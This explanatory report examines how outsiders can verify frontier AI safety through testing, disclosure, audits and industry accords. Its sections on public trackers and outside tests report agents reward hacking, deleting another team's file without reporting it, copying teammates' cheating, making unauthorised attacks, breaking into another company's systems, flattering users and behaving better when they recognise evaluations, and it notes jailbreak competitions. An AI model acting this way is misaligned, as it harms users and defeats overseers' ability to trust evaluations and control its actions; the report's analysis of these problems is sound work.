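*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), led from Princeton University, ran AI agents through 21,730 attempts at tasks such as coding and customer service for about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt, excluding the cost of staff to design the tests and check the results. At that price, showing that a model fails less than once in 100,000 uses would cost about $550,000, because it takes 300,000 attempts without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in 10 million uses would cost about $55 million.

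Few customers would gain enough from testing a model themselves to justify the cost. In the warranty example, the careful developer's model had a 1% chance of a $10 million failure, and the careless developer's had a 5% chance. If half of developers are careless, a hospital that picks one at random expects to lose $0.3 million, compared with $0.1 million if it picks a careful one. Even a perfect test is therefore worth at most $0.2 million to the hospital, and at most $20 to someone at home who would lose $1,000 from a failure. A hundred hospitals could afford a much better test together than any of them could alone, and they would avoid each paying separately for the same result.

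Consumers can try a model for a few days, read the developer's own safety report and look up what happened to other people. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks for users. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of them as severe, meaning the harm was critical or impossible to undo. Nobody has verified the complaints. The research organisation METR keeps a shorter list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone.

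These collections show what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody knows how many uses went well. A popular model will also attract more complaints than an equally safe one that few people use.

### What investors can check

An investor considering a $1 billion stake in a private company can afford a thorough investigation. The investor can question managers, read contracts and accounts, and sometimes negotiate a seat on the board, but still relies heavily on what the company discloses. The venture capital firm Sequoia wrote off about $214 million in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and told its backers that it had investigated FTX rigorously.

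A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose more. Under US law, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading share filing, and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too unless they investigated with reasonable care. This makes a filing more credible than a blog post, but the government does not vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's October 2026 filing warns that no regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy.

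Anthropic's filing is most informative about who controls the company. A trust elects most of the directors, but a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters put to shareholders. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Investors can therefore work out who could stop the release of a dangerous model, but not whether those people would do it.

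The filing's list of risks is harder to interpret. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the list runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when Meta went public. Adding a risk to the list takes almost no effort, so its length doesn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice for safety. A company that wants to reassure investors would have a reason to do both.

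In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. Investors have little reason to ask for one unless the company would have to pay for harm to others.

### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Even if someone else does the testing, customers have to make good use of the results. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do with a small version of Akerlof's lemons market. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about 10 pence, for every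 correct answer.

Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The bad systems had poor training data, but a third of them still scored well on accuracy tests, as a model might if tested only on easy cases. The ten systems changed after every decision, so participants could not find a good one and stick with it.

The experiment had seven conditions. Six of them, with 50 participants each, varied whether three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and whether participants saw only the systems' names or also their accuracy scores. In the seventh, nine systems were bad and 30 participants saw both accuracy and data quality, which identified the one good system with certainty.

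The researchers expected people on their own to be correct about 55% of the time. The table, calculated from the figures above, shows how often the chosen system would be correct if participants picked at random from those without a low score.

| Bad systems in ten | Names only | Accuracy shown | Accuracy and data quality shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | not tested |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | not tested |
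| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

A typical participant should therefore always have delegated when three systems were bad, and never when nine were, unless data quality was shown. With six bad systems, seeing the accuracy scores should have changed the decision from not delegating to delegating.

Participants delegated less when more of the systems were bad, but they adjusted far too little. In the six conditions without full disclosure, they delegated 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. They learned little over the 30 rounds, although they found out after each decision whether it had been correct. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

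Showing accuracy scores did not significantly change how often participants delegated, but it did help them avoid bad systems. For every ten decisions, they earned 36 more coins when three systems were bad and 24 more when six were, which is roughly one extra correct answer. With nine bad systems, the gain was only 8 coins and could have been due to chance. Showing the scores almost offset the loss in earnings from having six bad systems instead of three.

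Under full disclosure, participants almost always avoided the bad systems when they delegated, but they delegated only 57.7% of decisions. They earned about 20% less than they would have by delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI for other reasons, but the experiment did not test these explanations.

The experiment showed that people with no special expertise can benefit from a simple, incomplete label, which is encouraging for AI safety. But it tested accuracy and data quality, not catastrophic safety. Participants also got immediate feedback and could trust every score, and sellers couldn't change their behaviour to get better scores. Erlei and colleagues caution that if bad systems were unsafe rather than inaccurate, users might underestimate the risks even with full disclosure.

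### When some buyers are experts

Buyers differ in how well they can judge an AI model. Kurlat and Scheuer (2017), in *Signaling to Experts*, added such differences to Spence's model of education. Employers see each worker's education and can also interview and test applicants, which some do better than others. In one version of the model, employers sometimes mistake an unproductive worker for a productive one but never make the opposite mistake. Some productive workers then skip education and take jobs with expert employers, who can tell that they are productive.

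The earlier example of safety spending shows how this could work for AI. Outsiders would pay 100 for a careful developer's model and nothing for a careless one's, but a careful developer had to spend 50 on a signal to earn that 100. It would be just as well off selling its model for 50 without a signal.

Suppose 40 careful and 60 careless developers offer their models for 50 without a signal. A buyer that chooses at random gets a model worth 40 on average and loses 10. An expert buyer whose tests reject 90% of the careless developers chooses among 40 careful developers and 6 careless ones. Its model is worth 87 on average, so it gains 37. Any buyer that rejects more than a third of the careless developers will profit on average.

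If only 10 careful developers skipped the signal, buyers would have to reject more than five-sixths of the careless ones to profit. Fewer buyers would then find testing worthwhile, so fewer careful developers would benefit from skipping the signal. The same market can thus settle at different levels of signalling. In one outcome, every careful developer signals, and the experts' skill is useless because all the developers who don't signal are careless.

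In Kurlat and Scheuer's model, everyone is better off with less signalling because the signal, education, is pure waste. AI developers may be different, because their signal could be safety work that also protects bystanders. Expert buyers who let developers skip that work could then make those bystanders less safe.

Buyers may also put too little or too much effort into becoming experts. To find out which, Kurlat and Scheuer take the careful seller's signalling cost as a fraction of the careless seller's, and multiply it by the percentage increase in the number of careful sellers who skip the signal when demand rises by 1%. Buyers do too little if the result is above one. In the example, the cost ratio is one half, so buyers do too little if a 1% rise in demand raises the number of careful developers who skip the signal by more than 2%.

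In another version of the model, buyers sometimes reject good sellers by mistake. The good sellers who are easiest to recognise get the full price without signalling, those who are harder to recognise accept lower prices, and those who are hardest to recognise have to signal. A careful developer whose unusual safety methods few buyers understand could be in the last group.

Kurlat and Scheuer's model fits some AI companies better than others. It assumes that each buyer hires one worker and each worker takes one job, whereas a frontier developer sells the same AI model to millions of people. A developer that needs a signal to convince ordinary customers will pay for one even if every bank and hospital already trusts it. A small company that sells only to a few hospitals could more easily rely on their expertise instead. Kurlat and Scheuer note that signalling and screening are no different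 in their model, because buyers and sellers can trade on any combination of price and signal and nobody has to propose terms first.

### A public tracker

Customers who are not experts can use tests that experts publish. For example, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, covering 17 kinds of test and 78 models. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats by satisfying the checks on a task without doing what the user wanted. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

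Gray Swan ran agents through 25 such scenarios, repeating each version five times. The cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
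| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance cannot explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%, and a customer could not have learned about it from the developers' advertising.

The results are evidence about individual models rather than developers. Google's models cheated at rates from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a customer who knows only that a model comes from Google can't predict well how often it will cheat. The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads.

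Gray Swan also holds public competitions to break models' safeguards, and has paid over $1 million in prizes since September 2024. Participants have held 8.5 million conversations with the models, or about 12 cents in prize money per conversation. In the November 2026 competition, 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke a model. About three-quarters failed, so a company learns little about a model's safety if one of its own employees tries to break it and fails.

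In that competition, 0.3% of attempts got past the safeguards of the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. Faisal reports that the company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private tests to developers. It is working on 12 more tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

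### What outside tests miss

A test of a few hundred runs can measure cheating that happens 5% of the time, but it will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses. Testers can improve their chances by concentrating on the situations where failure is most likely, but only if they can identify those situations.

Testers can also disagree about how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. Many of these attempts ended with the model looking up the answer. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating. An earlier study of the same set of tasks had found cheating in 3.4% of successes, and the US standards agency NIST had found it in 0.3% of all records. Some of the gap exists because the studies covered different models and counted cheating differently, but a customer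 who had read only the earlier figures would have thought cheating was rare. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tries to reduce this disagreement by planting loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when a model uses one.

Cheating can also distort tests of what models can do. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of this kind. A model may therefore seem able to complete a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test.

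Customers may use a model in conditions very different from those it was tested in. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and found that agents who rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that runs agents in teams could get much worse behaviour than tests of single agents suggest.

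Test results also go out of date. Gray Swan's newest reports include four models tested between 12 and 18 November 2026, and a newer model isn't always better behaved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on other organisations' simulated systems more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Developers also sometimes change a model without renaming it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter its users. A customer that tested GPT-4o in March would have missed the problem.

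AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and with some safeguards switched off, to see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it. Ordinary customers can test only the finished product. If its safeguards block every attack, customers can't tell whether the model itself is well behaved or would be dangerous if someone got past the safeguards.

Customers also cannot see how a developer uses its models internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 during one of OpenAI's own tests. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages. Customers could not have detected this by testing a released model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal use, but that is the developer's own account.

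Models can also recognise when someone is testing them. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model may behave no differently when it recognises a test, but if it behaves better, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never in a test that it recognises, and it recognises 83% of tests. Its measured rate of misbehaviour would be only 1.7%.

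### Ordinary users

Neither signalling nor screening seems to work for people who use chatbots at home. They cannot tell whether a developer's safety spending would have cost more if its model were unsafe, they gain too little from a test to justify paying for it, and they can't negotiate the terms of service. They also may not know which version of a model they are using.

The argument is overstated for everyday reliability. Participants in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues had no special expertise, yet they used accuracy scores to avoid bad systems. An ordinary user can avoid a model that cheats in 62.8% of runs if a newspaper reports the figure. Large customers may also protect small ones without meaning to. If a bank refuses to buy a model until the developer fixes a flaw, everyone who uses the same model benefits.

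This protection is weaker when the bank gets a different product from the one consumers use. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train its models on business customers' data by default, but consumers have to opt out. Banks and hospitals also push hardest for what they need themselves, such as confidentiality and accuracy, which may do little to stop a model from helping a criminal attack someone else.

The argument is much stronger for rare catastrophes, because published scores do not measure them reliably and users learn almost nothing about them from experience. Institutional buyers have much the same problem. A hospital or bank can find more of a model's common faults than a home user can, but it would also need millions of tests to rule out a very rare failure, and it has no more right to see what the developer does with unreleased models.

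## Outside audits and who pays the auditor

If a developer gives an outside auditor access, the auditor can examine unreleased models, internal records and results the developer chose not to publish, none of which a customer can see by testing the finished model. The auditor can then share its conclusions with everyone else. This lets outsiders rely less on the developer's word, but they have to trust the auditor, which the developer usually chooses and often pays.

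### Proof that does not depend on expense

In the earlier example, being trusted was worth $100 million, and a careful developer had to spend $50 million on a signal because a careless one would have copied anything cheaper. Now suppose an honest auditor can tell the two apart for a fee of $1 million. The careless developer can afford the fee but has no reason to pay it, because the audit would reveal that it is careless. The careful developer pays $1 million and keeps $99 million.

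An outside audit is a form of verifiable disclosure, the release of information that others can check. It doesn't have to cost an unsafe developer more than a safe one, as a signal does, because a false claim would fail the check however much the developer spent. Spending more on an audit makes it more convincing only if the money buys a better check.

### Why silence should look bad

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that buyers may not need to demand proof if sellers can provide it cheaply. Suppose five developers' models would be worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 to a customer who knew how safe each one was. Each developer can prove its model's value for free, and none can fake the proof.

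If all five developers stay silent, customers will pay the average, $60. The developers of the $100 and $80 models gain by publishing their proof. Customers then know that a silent developer's model is worth $60, $40 or $20, and pay only the new average, $40. The developer of the $60 model now publishes too, which lowers the price of the remaining models to $30, so the developer of the $40 model follows. Only the developer of the $20 model is still silent, so customers can infer what its model is worth. Economists call this process unravelling. It is roughly the lemons market in reverse, because the best sellers prove their quality instead of leaving.

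The argument also applies to claims that are true but imprecise. If a developer reports that its model fails fewer than 5% of tests, a sceptical customer should assume a failure rate just under 5%, since a developer with a rate of 2% would have said so.

### Why developers can still keep quiet

Frontier developers publish long safety reports but also withhold a lot of information, and customers keep buying. Several of the argument's premises do not hold for AI.

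Proving that a model is safe costs money. If proof cost $15 per licence in the example, the developers of the $100, $80 and $60 models would still publish. The developer of the $40 model would not, because it would be left with $25, less than the $30 it could get by staying silent alongside the worst developer. If proof cost more than $40, nobody would publish. For a frontier developer, the auditor's fee is probably the smallest part of the cost. Publishing the evidence could also take up its best engineers' time, help rivals copy its methods and help people who are suing it.

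Careful developers also have good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help thieves, and the questions in a test of biological knowledge may be dangerous. Privacy law and export controls restrict what a company can share. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety should stay confidential, so they don't think transparency alone can solve the problem. Customers can infer little from the absence of a document that careful and careless developers would both withhold.

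Customers may not know whether a developer has any safety test results. Suppose half of developers have run a certain test, and half of all models would pass it. Developers whose models passed publish the result. Those whose models failed stay silent, as do those that never ran the test. A third of the silent developers' models would pass, so silence is a bad sign but far from proof of failure. A developer whose model failed therefore does better to hide the result.

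A sceptical customer can assume the worst only if the developer's claim states a precise limit, such as "fewer than 5%", instead of saying only that "our safeguards are robust". Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders mostly assess AI companies in general terms instead of verifying particular claims, partly because the companies have made few claims specific enough to verify. Under the companies' safety frameworks, a risk often has to be very high to count as unacceptable, and the frameworks are often vague about how well safeguards work.

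### What an auditor can do with secrets

An auditor can read secret evidence under a confidentiality agreement and publish only its conclusions, so the developer can prove a claim without revealing the evidence to its rivals. METR has done this on a small scale. It reviewed the unredacted version of one company's safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable.

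Brundage and colleagues describe how a full audit should work. The auditor and the developer sign a contract that fixes the scope, and the auditor chooses its criteria before seeing any results. The auditor works on the developer's premises or on monitored computers, so that secrets don't leak. The developer must not watch the tests or keep the questions, because it could use them to train its model to pass. The auditor repeats some of the developer's own tests, reads the records of past decisions and interviews staff. The developer can correct factual errors in the draft, and its objections go on the record. The public gets a summary of what the auditor examined, what it concluded and how confident it is, while the board and sometimes the regulator get the full report.

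If a developer refuses to show the auditor something and has no good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do. This brings back some of the logic of unravelling, because an auditor knows which records a developer ought to have and can judge whether an excuse is genuine, which a customer usually cannot.

Even an accurate audit can mislead. The auditor might approve a company's best-known model while the company's staff use a riskier one, or test a model with filters that the company later relaxes. The auditor might also find the public service well protected without checking the computers that store the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including how it uses its chips, since chips that nobody can account for may be running an undisclosed model. They also want each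 conclusion to expire automatically when the facts behind it change.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much they can rule out. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; testing of one system, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
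| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal safety records, partial access to the workings of models, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; differences between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
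| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could say that the company had not hidden any training run above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant for cases where each side assumes the other will cheat, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

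Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The forecasts for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments starting soon. Several co-authors work for organisations that test models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and those organisations would get more work if auditing spread.

The two levels that looked feasible in 2026 are much better at catching mistakes than lies. Suppose 200 developers volunteer for an AAL-2 audit, of which 100 are careful, 50 are negligent and 50 are deliberately hiding something. If all the careful developers pass, and the audit catches 80% of the negligent ones but only 10% of the deceptive ones, then 155 developers pass, including 10 negligent and 45 deceptive ones. The audit is still worth having, because careful developers make up about 65% of those that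 pass, compared with 50% of those that volunteered, and because it shows negligent developers what to fix. But a pass should not do much to reassure outsiders who suspect a particular company of lying.

### How a developer can influence its auditor

In the auditee-pays model, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. The standard safeguard is a fee that doesn't depend on the result. This does not remove the conflict of interest, because the auditor still wants to be hired again.

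Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 a year in profit from a developer, and expects to keep the work for five years if it approves the developer's models. If it approves a dangerous model, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out, which would cost it $5 million in lost business. Approving the model therefore protects $1 million of future profit at an expected cost of $500,000. If an independent body assigned auditors to developers, the auditor would not lose work by writing a harsh report, and the risk of being caught would give it a reason to be honest.

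Letting developers choose their auditors can help a careless developer win approval even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 30% chance of missing what is wrong with a careless developer. A developer that can quietly try five auditors, whose mistakes are independent, has an 83% chance of finding at least one that will approve it. Outsiders could guard against this if developers had to announce each audit before it started.

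In other industries, some rules treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that frontier AI may have too few companies for auditors to stay under such limits. An auditor whose only clients were six developers paying equal amounts would get about 17% of its fees from each.

An auditor that takes no money from developers still needs their permission to see unreleased models. If it publishes something embarrassing, the developer may not invite it back. Brundage and colleagues also report that developers negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each tester and can influence when the testing happens, what it covers and what the tester may publish. Some developers don't reveal who tested their models. OpenAI has published extracts from its agreements with testers. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group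 of testing organisations founded in December 2025, has drafted a standard that requires testers to disclose their financial ties.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Highly polluting plants there have to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the environmental regulator. The rules were already strict on paper. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

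Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years, 2009 and 2010, and left the others to choose and pay their own auditors as before. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
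- The auditor's fee came from a central fund. It was 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant, compared with about 24,000 rupees under the old system, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

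The researchers also sent engineers to some plants in the old system, without telling the auditors. For particulates (fine dust in the smoke from boilers), auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had reported readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) at 73% of plants, while the engineers found such readings at 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

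Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to make such false reports. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most. But auditors in the new system still made some false reports. They placed 39% of plants just below the limit for particulates, while the engineers placed 14% there.

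Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, and any auditor paid less than the work costs would be tempted to invent the numbers. The trial is therefore weak evidence for a reform that changes only who pays.

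The same reform would probably be less effective for AI. An engineer can measure the smoke from a factory chimney again ten days later and get a comparable number. A second laboratory can rerun a test on the same version of a model, but nobody can measure the model's chance of causing a catastrophe in this way. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign at random, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety testing of frontier AI.

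Plants in Gujarat also had good reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of them in the year before the trial. An accurate audit of an AI developer will do less to change its behaviour if nobody acts on the findings.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and the largest agencies charge the issuers, the borrowers whose bonds they rate. In one of two studies Duflo and colleagues cite on how this affects ratings, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers seemed to have more business at stake. A difference in the agencies' methods would not obviously explain that pattern.

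Griffin and Tang studied ratings of collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans that played a large part in the 2008 financial crisis. Within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients, and the size of the difference predicted later downgrades. The agency had the expertise to judge the loans correctly, but investors relied on the less accurate judgement.

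In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree to charge for their work up front. Issuers could no longer withhold the fee if they disliked a rating, but they could still take their next bond to another agency. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. After the Enron scandal, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) called for companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

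Ratings also show why it is hard to charge the users of information. American agencies sold their ratings to investors until about 1970. A common explanation for the change is that photocopiers made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Customers of AI developers could share audit reports in the same way.

### Who else could pay

AI testing organisations currently rely on a mix of donations and payments from developers. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to study alternatives urgently, before the industry grows much further, but don't recommend one because there is so little evidence. They do specify that at AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay.

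They are most hopeful about insurers and regulators. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a developer's risk, so it wants an accurate audit. But many insurers are excluding AI risks, and an insurer that covers them has no financial reason to estimate damage above its policy limit. If the limit is $100 million, it loses the same amount whether an accident does $100 million or $100 billion of damage. It also has a commercial reason to keep a good audit secret from competing insurers. Outsiders would then learn only whether it was willing to sell a policy.

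Banks and hospitals could pay for an audit together, though each would prefer to let the others pay. They would want the audit to be accurate, but mostly about failures that would hurt them.

A compulsory levy on developers avoids that problem. If developers had combined sales of $50 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $50 million a year, enough for ten audits at $5 million each. Developers might pass the levy on to their customers, but that wouldn't affect the auditor's independence. Control over spending would affect it, because developers who jointly controlled the fund could still favour lenient auditors.

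An auditor funded by donations can publish a harsh report without losing a fee, and its donors have no model to sell. It may still worry about what they think, particularly if they have strong views about AI or own shares in a developer. Donations can also stop, and the auditor depends on developers for access.

Governments can pay for more expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR has between 21 and 50 employees. A government can also require audits by law. But it may want its country's companies to win the AI race or depend on them for military software, and its priorities can change after an election.

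None of these funding sources is clearly best, and who pays the auditor may matter less than who selects it. A levy that each developer could spend on an auditor of its choice would keep most of the problems of the auditee-pays model. If an independent body selected the auditor and guaranteed its access, it would matter much less whether the developer paid.

### METR's independence

METR is one of the best-known outside evaluators of frontier AI, and it investigated the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs developers to give it access.

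The remaining worries are mostly about personal ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. If so, the investigator was not judging a spouse's organisation at the time, but Christiano might already have been expecting the appointment. There is no public evidence that he was, or that the relationship affected the findings.

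An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Critics, including some in the White House, also object to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about dangerous AI. Those links might make an evaluator too harsh on developers, and friendships or former jobs at developers might make it too lenient. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

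Ties to the industry may compromise an auditor's independence, but an auditor without any may not know where to look. Brundage and colleagues suggest a waiting period for people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction. If that would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no financial stake in the company.

Some other candidates for the job are further from the safety movement. The defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for its clients. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. A rival would have the expertise and a strong incentive to find faults, but also an incentive to exaggerate them. Few companies would willingly show a competitor their unreleased models.

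### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and OpenAI's president signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an accord with President Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company promised to put safety controls in place and to work with an independent external auditor who would assess whether the controls were effective. A committee of the company's board would then evaluate the reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and according to its text, it may make sense to turn the promises into law later.

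The accord originally had no deadlines. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October, as reported in Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and in early December it agreed on dates with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
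| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check whether the company is complying |

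This is the auditee-pays model with few of the safeguards that the Gujarat trial tested. Each company hires its own auditor, and none of the deadlines requires an independent check of the auditor's work. The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor that starts in January may have to judge a company against standards that the company is still writing.

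Outsiders can't learn much about any one company from its signature on the accord. All six companies signed, even though some of their models cheated far more often than others in Gray Swan's tests. A company that breaks its promise faces no fine, though it may get bad publicity and annoy the president.

The companies' choices over the next few months could be more informative. Outsiders will want to know whom each company hired, whether the auditor can see unreleased models, which assurance level it is working to and whether it may publish its conclusions. A company could meet the first deadline by ordering the narrowest AAL-1 audit and showing the report only to its board.

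The accord could also start some unravelling. Once all six companies have auditors, outsiders will know that audit reports should exist, and if one company publishes a good report, the others will have to explain why they haven't. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. A company that dislikes its auditor's findings can therefore keep saying that the audit is still going on.

### A standards body run by the industry

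Auditors also need someone to check them. For American companies that sell shares to the public, a non-profit body created after the Enron scandal sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the government approving its standards.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been planning their own standards body. Their talks began before Dario Amodei publicly called for joint testing and auditing on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Three days after his call, OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies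 had at first wanted federal oversight.

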